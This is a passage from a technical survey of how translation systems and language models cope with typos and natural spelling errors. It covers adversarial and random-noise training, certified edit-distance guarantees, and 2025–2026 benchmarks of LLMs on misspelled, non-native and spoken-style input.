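The inequality does not apply outside the four edits, and the results there were uneven. The version trained on chosen edits did well on keyboard typos, which are mostly single replaced letters, but scored 7.8 on scrambled words. On natural errors it gained 4.5 points over clean training in French and German and 2 points in Czech. In French it still lost 13.5 points to natural errors, compared with only 5 to edits selected using the gradient to hurt it. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that training on harder errors makes a system more robust to weaker ones. Their results support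 this for errors that resemble the training edits, but they needed to add scrambling, an extreme kind of noise, separately.

Part of the lead of training on chosen edits over training on random ones may come from unequal training data and tests. The system trained on chosen edits also trained on clean sentences, while the one trained on random edits apparently did not. Karpukhin and colleagues' results suggest that correct words in the training text help with natural errors, so the clean sentences may account for some of the 2-point lead on those errors. In the test on chosen edits, the attack on systems trained on random errors started from text that already contained such errors, so the system that scored 13.6 was tested on about twice as many edits as the one that scored 31.9.

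The attack was also fairly weak. It made one edit per word based on a single estimate and did not check the result, so a more thorough attacker would probably lower the score to well below 31.9.

Michel and colleagues show how heavily protection can depend on the set of errors. They trained word-based translators against two of their own gradient attacks, then attacked the translators by swapping letters. The figures are the share of its chrF score each system lost, so lower is better.

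| Training | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.1% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Against replacement with any word | 26.0% | 26.2% | 25.7% |
| Against letter swaps | 16.5% | 17.2% | 15.7% |

The attack that can use any word does the most damage to translations, but training against it made the systems slightly worse at handling swapped letters. The two sets of errors don't overlap, because the attack substitutes words from the vocabulary and the letter swaps produce only strings outside it. The training also taught systems to ignore the source, for example when the attack changed "why do this?" to "building do this?" but the target remained the translation of "why do this?". Systems trained only on the attack's sentences lost 2 to 3 chrF points on clean text, while those trained only on letter swaps lost less than half a point.

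Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), at Google, found that training against attacks can even improve clean translation. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, they replaced up to a quarter of the source words during training, using the gradient to pick the most harmful of ten plausible replacements that a language model proposed for each word. They also altered the correct earlier words that the decoder reads during training, so that it would learn to continue after a mistake.

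On Chinese–English news, this raised the BLEU score on clean text from 44.6 to 47.0. When they randomly replaced 15% of the source words with similar ones, the ordinary system scored 35.7 and theirs 39.9. Of that 4.2-point lead, 2.4 points were already present on clean text. Most of the gain on clean text came from the changes on the decoder's side, since source attacks alone raised the score by less than a point.

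This test gives little evidence about typos because it contained none. Some of the replacements also change the meaning. The opening example in the paper by Cheng and colleagues replaces the Chinese word for "he" with the word for "she", so a correct translation should change too.

### Guarantees within a few edits

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, so some methods compute a guarantee that no text within a certain edit distance of the input gets a different label. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

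One method, in *RS-Del* (2023), has a classifier vote on many copies of a text from which a program has deleted units at random. Suppose the program deletes each letter with probability p, and an attacker replaces r letters. In a share pʳ of the copies, all r replaced letters are gone, and those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. So the attacker can change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the correct label originally had a share μ of the votes, it keeps at least

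μ − 1 + pʳ

If the label needs half the votes, it is safe as long as this lower bound is above one half. With μ = 0.99, the guarantee covers six edits at p = 0.9 and none at p = 0.5. To protect a text against six edits, the classifier has to recognize its label with nine letters in ten missing, which is very hard for a short review. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves a similar guarantee and shows that, for a given number of edits, replacements are the hardest case.

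Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, train a classifier so that a one-character edit can change its scores by only a limited amount. The gap between the top two scores then gives a number of edits that cannot change the label, and computing it takes a single run of the model. On AG-News, a collection of news items with four topics, they could guarantee correct labels for 38.80% of items after one edit and 13.93% after two. These are lower bounds, so the true accuracy under attack may be higher. But a classifier that labelled every item "sports" would be right about a quarter of the time however many letters an attacker changed, so the two-edit guarantee has little practical value.

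Real errors often lie outside such limits. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their four edits could produce 80% of the natural German errors in their collection, 70% of the French and 64% of the Czech. Levenshtein distance is stricter about swaps and counts "recieve" for "receive" as two edits. "Accross" is one edit from "across", but "ppl" is three from "people", "tmrw" four from "tomorrow" and French "catho" five from "catholique".

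The limit also applies to a whole text, so a longer text is more likely to exceed it. In the English tweets of MultiLexNorm, 6.9 of every 100 words are changed. At that rate, a 40-word post would have three or more changed words a little over half the time if the changes fell at random. A guarantee for two edits would not cover those posts. Robust Encodings avoids this problem by allowing an edit in every word, but it covers only typos that keep the first and last letters and the spaces in place.

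The same limits can also allow edits that change a text's meaning. "It is now good" and "It is not good" differ by one letter, so a sentiment classifier that kept its label for every text within one edit would be wrong about one of them. No classifier can be correct on every text and also keep its label under every such edit, so a higher robustness figure is not always better.

### Random errors called "adversarial"

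Several early researchers, including Belinkov and Bisk, used the word "adversarial" for random noise. Cheng and colleagues say they don't distinguish natural noise from deliberate attacks, and they call every altered input an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues write of "natural adversarial" typos but use a search to choose them. When a paper from this period describes a system as "robust to adversarial examples", readers have to check whether anyone searched for harmful errors.

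The distinction matters because good average-case robustness does not guarantee good worst-case robustness. If a tester puts one random typo in each of 300 texts and the model fails on none of them, the tester can be about 95% confident that random typos cause failures less than 1% of the time. But every text might still have a typo that breaks the model, as the table of invented cases shows.

Random tests are still a good way to find faults. A model that fails on random typos also fails on the worst ones. Testing 1,000 texts with one random typo each takes 1,000 runs, while trying 200 typos on each takes 200,000. If two of the 200 typos for each text are harmful, the random test will find about ten failures.

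Ford and colleagues recommend testing image models on random noise as a check on claimed defenses. Worst-case robustness is so hard to compute exactly that researchers usually estimate it with attacks, and some defenses made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues tested several of these failed defenses on random noise and found that none of them helped there either, so a simple noise test would have revealed that they had failed. They conclude that a model must be perfectly robust to average corruptions before it can be robust in the worst case. This also holds for text, as long as the random errors come from the set that the attacker may use.

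Testing a text defense on random noise is a weaker check than testing it against an attacker, because a defense can help with random typos and still leave the model open to many attacks. The model that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on random edits would easily pass a noise test.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Few recent tests measure both average-case and worst-case robustness on the same model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia passages, picking 5% or 30% of the tokens in each passage at random. At each chosen position, the attack used the gradient to list 50 promising replacements, tried all of them and kept the most harmful. As a baseline, they put random tokens in the same positions. Each model then continued the passage, and they measured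 how far its text differed from its continuation of the clean passage, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | 5%, random | 5%, chosen | 30%, random | 30%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Chosen tokens did more harm than random ones in every case. At 5%, they changed the continuation a third to almost a half more than random tokens did. At 30% the difference was smaller, probably because that many random tokens already spoil the passage, just as random edits in every word spoiled the translations in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments.

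The attack's strength came from trying many candidate tokens. Chan and colleagues also report the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. On the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of tokens replaced, random tokens gave a loss of 8.52. The gradient's single best guess, used without checking, gave a barely higher loss of 8.91, while checking 100 candidates gave 11.65. The loss is a questionable measure of damage, though, because a good language model should assign a low probability to a random token.

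The attack changed tokens, so the results apply to typos only by analogy. It chose what to put in each position but not which positions to change, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of word to change matters a great deal. The true worst case would therefore be worse than the table shows.

*Brittlebench* (2026) measures something between average-case and worst-case robustness. For each group of changes to a prompt, it reports a model's largest drop in accuracy and the range between the best and the worst kind of change. The largest drop is a worst case over kinds of change, but it is averaged over all the test questions, so a model can look much more robust than it would under a worst case for each question. For example, if a model gets 90% of questions right with dropped letters and 90% with swapped letters, its accuracy with the worse kind of error is 90%. But if it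 fails on different questions each time, an attacker who can choose the kind of error for each question reduces its accuracy to 80%.

Most tests still draw one random set of typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) did this for 41 open models that had to recognize what users wanted from short requests. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points of accuracy, while the other models with reasonable accuracy on clean text lost between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost almost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's loss amounts to six or seven of the 500 requests, and the paper warns that other random typos could give a different result. A second draw would give a better estimate of the average, but not of how the model would do against someone trying to make it fail.

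## How large multilingual models and language models handle typos

In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, natural errors cut translation systems' BLEU scores by more than half. Peters and Martins tested whether newer systems were as fragile. They took sentences from FLORES-200, a test set that exists in about 200 languages, and made one typing error per word in 10% to 100% of the source words. Each error swapped two neighboring letters, dropped or doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one from a neighboring key on that language's keyboard. They translated between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions.

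The comparison covered the same four systems as the tests of spelling correctors: the small single-direction OPUS models, the multilingual NLLB, the language model Tower, and GPT-3.5, whose design and training data are unknown.

To express each system's decline as one number, they fitted a straight line to its COMET scores:

COMET(q) − COMET(0) ≈ slope · q

Here q is the share of source words with an error. The slope, called COMET-slope, is the number of points the system would lose if every word contained an error (q = 1). The table gives the results for English to German.

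| System | Parameters | Clean COMET | Swap | Drop | Double | Neighboring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

OPUS was the least robust system for every error type and direction, and GPT-3.5 was the most robust in 31 of the 32 combinations. Weaker translation ability is unlikely to have contributed to OPUS's poor robustness, even from English to German, the only direction in which the clean scores differ by more than 3 points. OPUS and GPT-3.5 were only 1.1 points apart on clean English-to-French translation, but their slopes for swaps were −71.0 and −4.5.

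The slopes also give a rough estimate for ordinary text. At the misspelling rate of English Reddit comments, about 2%, swaps would lower OPUS's score by 1.6 points, NLLB's by 0.5, Tower's by 0.4 and GPT-3.5's by less than 0.1. Judging by the figures of Kocmi and colleagues, readers would usually notice the OPUS loss, but the GPT-3.5 loss would be far too small to see. However, Peters and Martins didn't test error rates below 10%, and the older subword system Nematus lost more per error at low rates than a straight line suggests.

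GPT-3.5 lost much of its advantage on Korean source text. Its slope for swaps was −20.9 from Korean to English, close to NLLB's −22.9. NLLB handled swaps and dropped letters better than Tower when translating into English, while Tower did better when translating from English. Tower is built on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, so its training data probably contained more English typos than German or Korean ones.

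Mistakes by the newer systems can also be harder to notice. Peters and Martins measured how predictable the English output was to GPT-2, an older language model, as a rough test of fluency. As they swapped letters in more French words, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, although NLLB's translations became much less accurate.

### Size, languages and tokenizers

OPUS is at least 14 times smaller than NLLB and Tower, and it is the only one of the four systems with a separate model for each direction. Either difference might explain its fragility, so Peters and Martins repeated the English-to-French swap test with three more models.

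With typos, the scores of M2M-1.2B, which covers 100 languages, fell nearly as much as those of OPUS. NLLB-1.3B is also multilingual and about the same size, but its scores fell about as slowly as those of the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB, so being large and multilingual is not enough to make a model robust. The scores of a 600-million-parameter NLLB fell faster than those of the larger NLLB models but more slowly than those of M2M and OPUS, which suggests that size helps within a model family. But this small model was trained to imitate a 54-billion-parameter one, so it differs from the others in more than size.

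Peters and Martins leave the cause open. NLLB's training text may have contained more misspellings, or more varied ones, than M2M's. Niu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation when BPE-dropout did not help their large models on Reddit comments.

The tokenizer doesn't explain the ranking either. The table shows the average number of tokens per word, with and without a neighboring-key error in every word. For Korean, it also shows the overlap between the clean and misspelled token sequences (100 means identical) and the COMET-slope for translation into English.

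| System | English, clean | English, errors | Korean, clean | Korean, errors | Korean, overlap | Korean, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 2.93 | 33.8 | −38.5 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.02 | 42.3 | −26.4 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 6.37 | 7.44 | 71.9 | −23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 4.17 | 5.12 | 62.8 | −16.3 |

The OPUS tokenizer splits misspelled English words into the most pieces, which fits its poor scores. But NLLB and GPT-3.5 split them into almost the same number of pieces as each other, and NLLB's slope on English was about three times as steep as GPT-3.5's. In Korean, Tower and GPT-3.5 split even correct words into many small pieces, so a typo leaves most of the sequence intact. Tower's tokens overlapped more than GPT-3.5's, but Tower lost more points. With swapped letters, Tower also lost more than NLLB, although its overlap was 50.0 and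 NLLB's was 27.6.

Typos also slow translation because they give the model more tokens to process. This happens even when a missing letter makes the text shorter.

### How an encoder repairs an error

If the damage starts in the tokenizer, a robust model has to repair it in later layers. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) looked for this repair in the encoders of OPUS, M2M-100, NLLB and mBART, another multilingual translation model. Each sentence had one grammatical error, either a wrong article, a wrong preposition or a noun wrongly made singular or plural. Such errors are convenient to study because the wrong word is a real word with a known correct form.

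They trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each layer of the encoder. The probe receives a word's vector from that layer and predicts whether the word is grammatically correct. Its performance generally improved through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. For each layer, they also measured how far the vectors of the wrong words were from those of the correct words:

distance = 1 − CKA(wrong words, correct words)

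Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity between two sets of vectors, from 0 to 1. The distance from the correct form generally shrank from layer to layer. Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects an error and then moves the word's vector toward the correct form.

Issam and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that bring a misspelled word's vector closer to the correct word's vector. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which control how much information each word's vector takes in from the other words. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how far apart the two vectors then were. They call the heads that do most to bring the vectors together "Robustness Heads".

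Models fine-tuned on sentences with errors relied more on these heads. In English-to-Spanish translation, a wrong article lowered NLLB's COMET score by 0.74 points before this fine-tuning and by 0.01 points after it. Fine-tuning only the encoder made the models about as robust as fine-tuning the whole network, while fine-tuning only the decoder did not, which suggests that most of the correction happens in the encoder.

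The shrinking distance is weaker evidence of repair than it seems. Deeper layers mix in more information from the rest of the sentence, which is the same in both versions, so the two vectors would probably become more similar even if the network had no special way of handling errors. The experiments with attention heads are more convincing, but they too concern grammar rather than spelling. A misspelled word usually reaches the encoder as several unfamiliar tokens, which the encoder has to combine before it can move the result toward the right word.

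Some language models seem able to repair much worse damage than typos. A 2023 paper by Cao, Kojima and colleagues is subtitled "GPT-4 can almost perfectly handle unnatural scrambled text", and Peters and Martins cite it as one reason for including the related GPT-3.5 in their tests. By contrast, Belinkov and Bisk's systems trained on clean text scored below 2 BLEU points when all the letters in each word were shuffled.

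### Reddit comments and tweets

The newer systems also did better on real social media text. On MTNT's Reddit comments, translated from French to English, OPUS scored 80.1 on COMET, NLLB 80.7, Tower 82.8 and GPT-3.5 84.7. OPUS and GPT-3.5 were only 0.2 points apart on the clean French sentences of FLORES-200. For English to French, the gap between these two systems grew from 1.1 points on FLORES-200 to 3.8 on MTNT.

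Typos can explain only part of the wider gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5. Judging by the slopes for the four kinds of error, misspelling 2.18% of the English tokens should have widened it by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but it grew by 2.7. The rest presumably comes from slang, unfamiliar topics and casual grammar, because a large language model is trained on more of them.

The MultiLexNorm tweets have no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used a model to predict the quality of two translations, one of the original tweet and one of the corrected tweet. They gave the model the corrected tweet as the source in both cases. The table shows how much lower the translation of the original scored.

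| System | English–German | German–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The ranking is the same in all four directions, though other reference-free scores disagree about NLLB and Tower. The losses are also larger than the synthetic errors predict. From English to German, with 6.9% of words changed, the slope for swaps predicts losses of about 5.1 points for OPUS and 0.3 for GPT-3.5, but the measured losses were 6.5 and 1.2. This comparison is rough because the two scores have different scales, but many of the changed words in tweets are shortened forms such as "ppl", which are further from the standard spelling than a single typing error.

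### Realistic typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, published at the ACL conference in 2026, reports less encouraging results. It tests 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Half are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other half are instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow requests.

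The typos come from a program called MulTypo, which imitates typists in 12 languages. It is more likely to put typos in longer words and toward the end of a word, and it never changes the first letter. A wrong letter always comes from the key to the left or right of the intended one. MulTypo swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, since swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves numbers alone so that the correct answers to arithmetic problems stay the same.

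At least 15 people per language judged whether errors from MulTypo and from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences with MulTypo errors and 4.8 of 15 with the simpler program's errors. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo had no advantage.

The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering general knowledge questions, solving school arithmetic problems and translating. Scores fell in every model family as the share of misspelled words rose from 10% to 40% and 70%. The drop was small for judging pairs of sentences and large for arithmetic, where the Qwen models fell from about 40% correct on clean text to about 27% with 70% of words misspelled. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores but hardly narrowed the gap between clean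 and misspelled text.

The table shows what percentage of its score on clean text each instruction-tuned model lost when 10% of the words contained a typo, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

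Larger models lost less in two of the three families. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the base models. On arithmetic, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words had typos. Part of the reason is that a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. A tuned model that drops from 48 to 33 is still more useful than a base model that drops from 20 to 15, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to which model to choose.

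The paper concludes that English is consistently among the most robust languages, but its own figures support this only for Gemma and OLMo. With 10% typos, Gemma's English score rose slightly and OLMo's fell by 3.0%. Qwen's English score fell by 5.6%, more than its scores in French, German or Russian. Qwen's largest loss was 17.5%, in Bengali.

MulTypo may also underestimate the harm that real errors do. In one comparison, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters was given arithmetic problems with errors in 70% of the words. It solved 38.8% of them when the errors came from MulTypo, but 16.4% when they came from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of those edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain part of the difference. The gap was smaller in translation, with BLEU scores of 29.7 for MulTypo errors and 22.5 for Wikipedia errors.

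The program also can't imitate the errors people make when typing Chinese, in which they enter a word's pronunciation and then choose the characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* mentions READIN, a Chinese benchmark that covers these errors as well as errors from speech recognition.

### How both findings can hold

Peters and Martins compared new systems with old ones, while the MulTypo paper compares each model's performance on text with typos to its performance on clean text. A model can lose far less than its predecessors and still do worse on text with typos. Peters and Martins found losses in the newer systems too: NLLB and Tower would lose about 20 points if every English word contained a swap.

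Typos reduced translation quality only mildly in the MulTypo tests. When the share of misspelled words rose from 10% to 40%, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 35.4 to 31.4 BLEU with MulTypo errors, and from 35.2 to 28.1 with Wikipedia errors. Belinkov and Bisk's German subword system fell from 31.3 to 10.7 when the share of natural errors rose from about 4% to 38%. The languages and test sets differ, but the newer model lost much less quality.

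The tasks are also scored differently. A translation with one misread word still gets most of its score, whereas one misread word in an arithmetic problem can change the whole calculation, and a wrong final answer scores zero. The limit of 200 output tokens per problem may also have affected the arithmetic scores, because it left the models little room to work out a garbled question first.

### Typed and spoken questions

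In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on English arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions with varying rates of typing errors. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error and then fell steeply, by 30 to 40 points on school arithmetic once every word had one. This fits the MulTypo results for English, where a 10% typo rate reduced performance little or not at all in two of the three model families.

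The same kind of error did more harm when several fell in one word than when they were spread across many words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words were about twice as damaging as one error in each of 50%. A reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter from the words around it, but may be unable to guess a word with three.

Hu and colleagues also counted how many of a question's original tokens survived each change. Across 18 kinds of change, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the share of surviving tokens, but at only −0.28 with the number of added tokens. When they altered 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Peters and Martins likewise found doubled letters nearly harmless to NLLB and Tower, but in their tests swapping letters did about as much damage as dropping them, so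 keeping every letter of a word does not always help.

Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite typed questions as people might say them, with hesitations and false starts, or as a dictation program might tidy them up. On arithmetic and programming, scores were 6 to 7 points lower on the spoken-style versions than on the typed ones, but on multiple-choice questions there was no difference. Removing the "um"s did not help. Compressing the question into textbook form, which can drop facts needed for the answer, did the most harm. No one spoke the questions aloud, so the tests leave out the errors that speech recognition makes with real voices.

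One of the models, Qwen3-8B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows how many points it lost on 164 arithmetic problems with and without this reasoning.

| Change to the question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | about 0 |
| Neighboring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Conversational speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Compressed by a dictation tool | 27.0 | 33.5 |

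Reasoning removed most of the harm from typing errors. Hu and colleagues say reasoning helps models recover from changes that leave the original tokens in place, but replacing letters destroys tokens. A simpler explanation is that a misspelled question still contains the information needed to answer it, so a model with time to work out the words can recover it, whereas a compressed question may not. Small differences in this table mean little, because 7.5% of answers changed between right and wrong when the same clean question was asked twice.

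### Typos in non-native English

The strongest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 now have stronger successors, so these results may overstate how much typos affect the best models of late 2026.

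Liu and colleagues used a program to rewrite English questions as beginners with eight different native languages might phrase them. They then added MulTypo errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The columns for beginner English are averages over the eight native languages.

| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 70% typos | Beginner English | Beginner English, 70% typos |
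|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 |

GPT-5.2 lost less than a point with 10% typos and about 5 points with 70%, but it lost 15 points when the questions were rewritten in beginner's English. Rewriting a technical question this way may remove details that the answer depends on, so some of this loss could come from the questions rather than the model.

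To see whether the two problems make each other worse, Liu and colleagues added the separate losses and subtracted the combined loss. For GPT-5.2 with 70% typos, the table gives 15.3 + 4.9 − 19.7, or about half a point, so the losses are nearly additive. The paper reports an average of about 11 points for this model, which its own accuracy figures do not support. LLaMA's clean score may also be a copying error. It is identical to Qwen's, and LLaMA's accuracy drops by more than 10 points at the lowest typo rate but by only about 1 point when the questions are already in beginner English.

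Typos did more harm when the models had to follow detailed instructions. On IFEval, which checks by rule whether an answer meets the requirements in the prompt, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78% to 53% with 70% typos. This drop of 25.5 points was the largest among the four models. IFEval prompts often specify exact words or formats, and a typo in one of these can change the task. On open-ended questions, where another language model compared the answers with reference answers, the same typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by only about 1 point.

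None of these benchmarks measures whether typos affect how often a model refuses harmful requests. Typos could plausibly make a model fail to recognize a harmful request, or make it misread a harmless one and refuse it.

### Errors in the instruction to translate

People who use a language model to translate can make typos in their instructions as well as in the text to be translated. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, left the source text and the language names unchanged and put errors only in the rest of the prompt. For example, "Translate this" became "Tranzlate dhiss". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages from each of three language pairs.

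Spelling errors did the most harm, while clumsy phrasing and casual wording made little difference. Random letter changes hurt more on average than errors modeled on real writers' mistakes, which matches the MulTypo result that models cope better with humanlike typos. The models mostly got worse at following the instruction, adding comments around the translation or writing in the wrong language. Their translations were otherwise about as good as before.

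The choice of prompt affected translation quality more than most realistic errors did. The best prompt for one model could be the worst for another, and a good prompt with a few typos could beat a poor one without any. Short prompts were generally less sensitive to errors, partly because they consisted mostly of the language names and the text to be translated. With one short prompt, the number of realistic spelling errors had no link to translation quality. Schmidtová and colleagues also tried a minimal prompt with almost no words to misspell, which gave reasonable translations, but the best prompts did better when spelled correctly.
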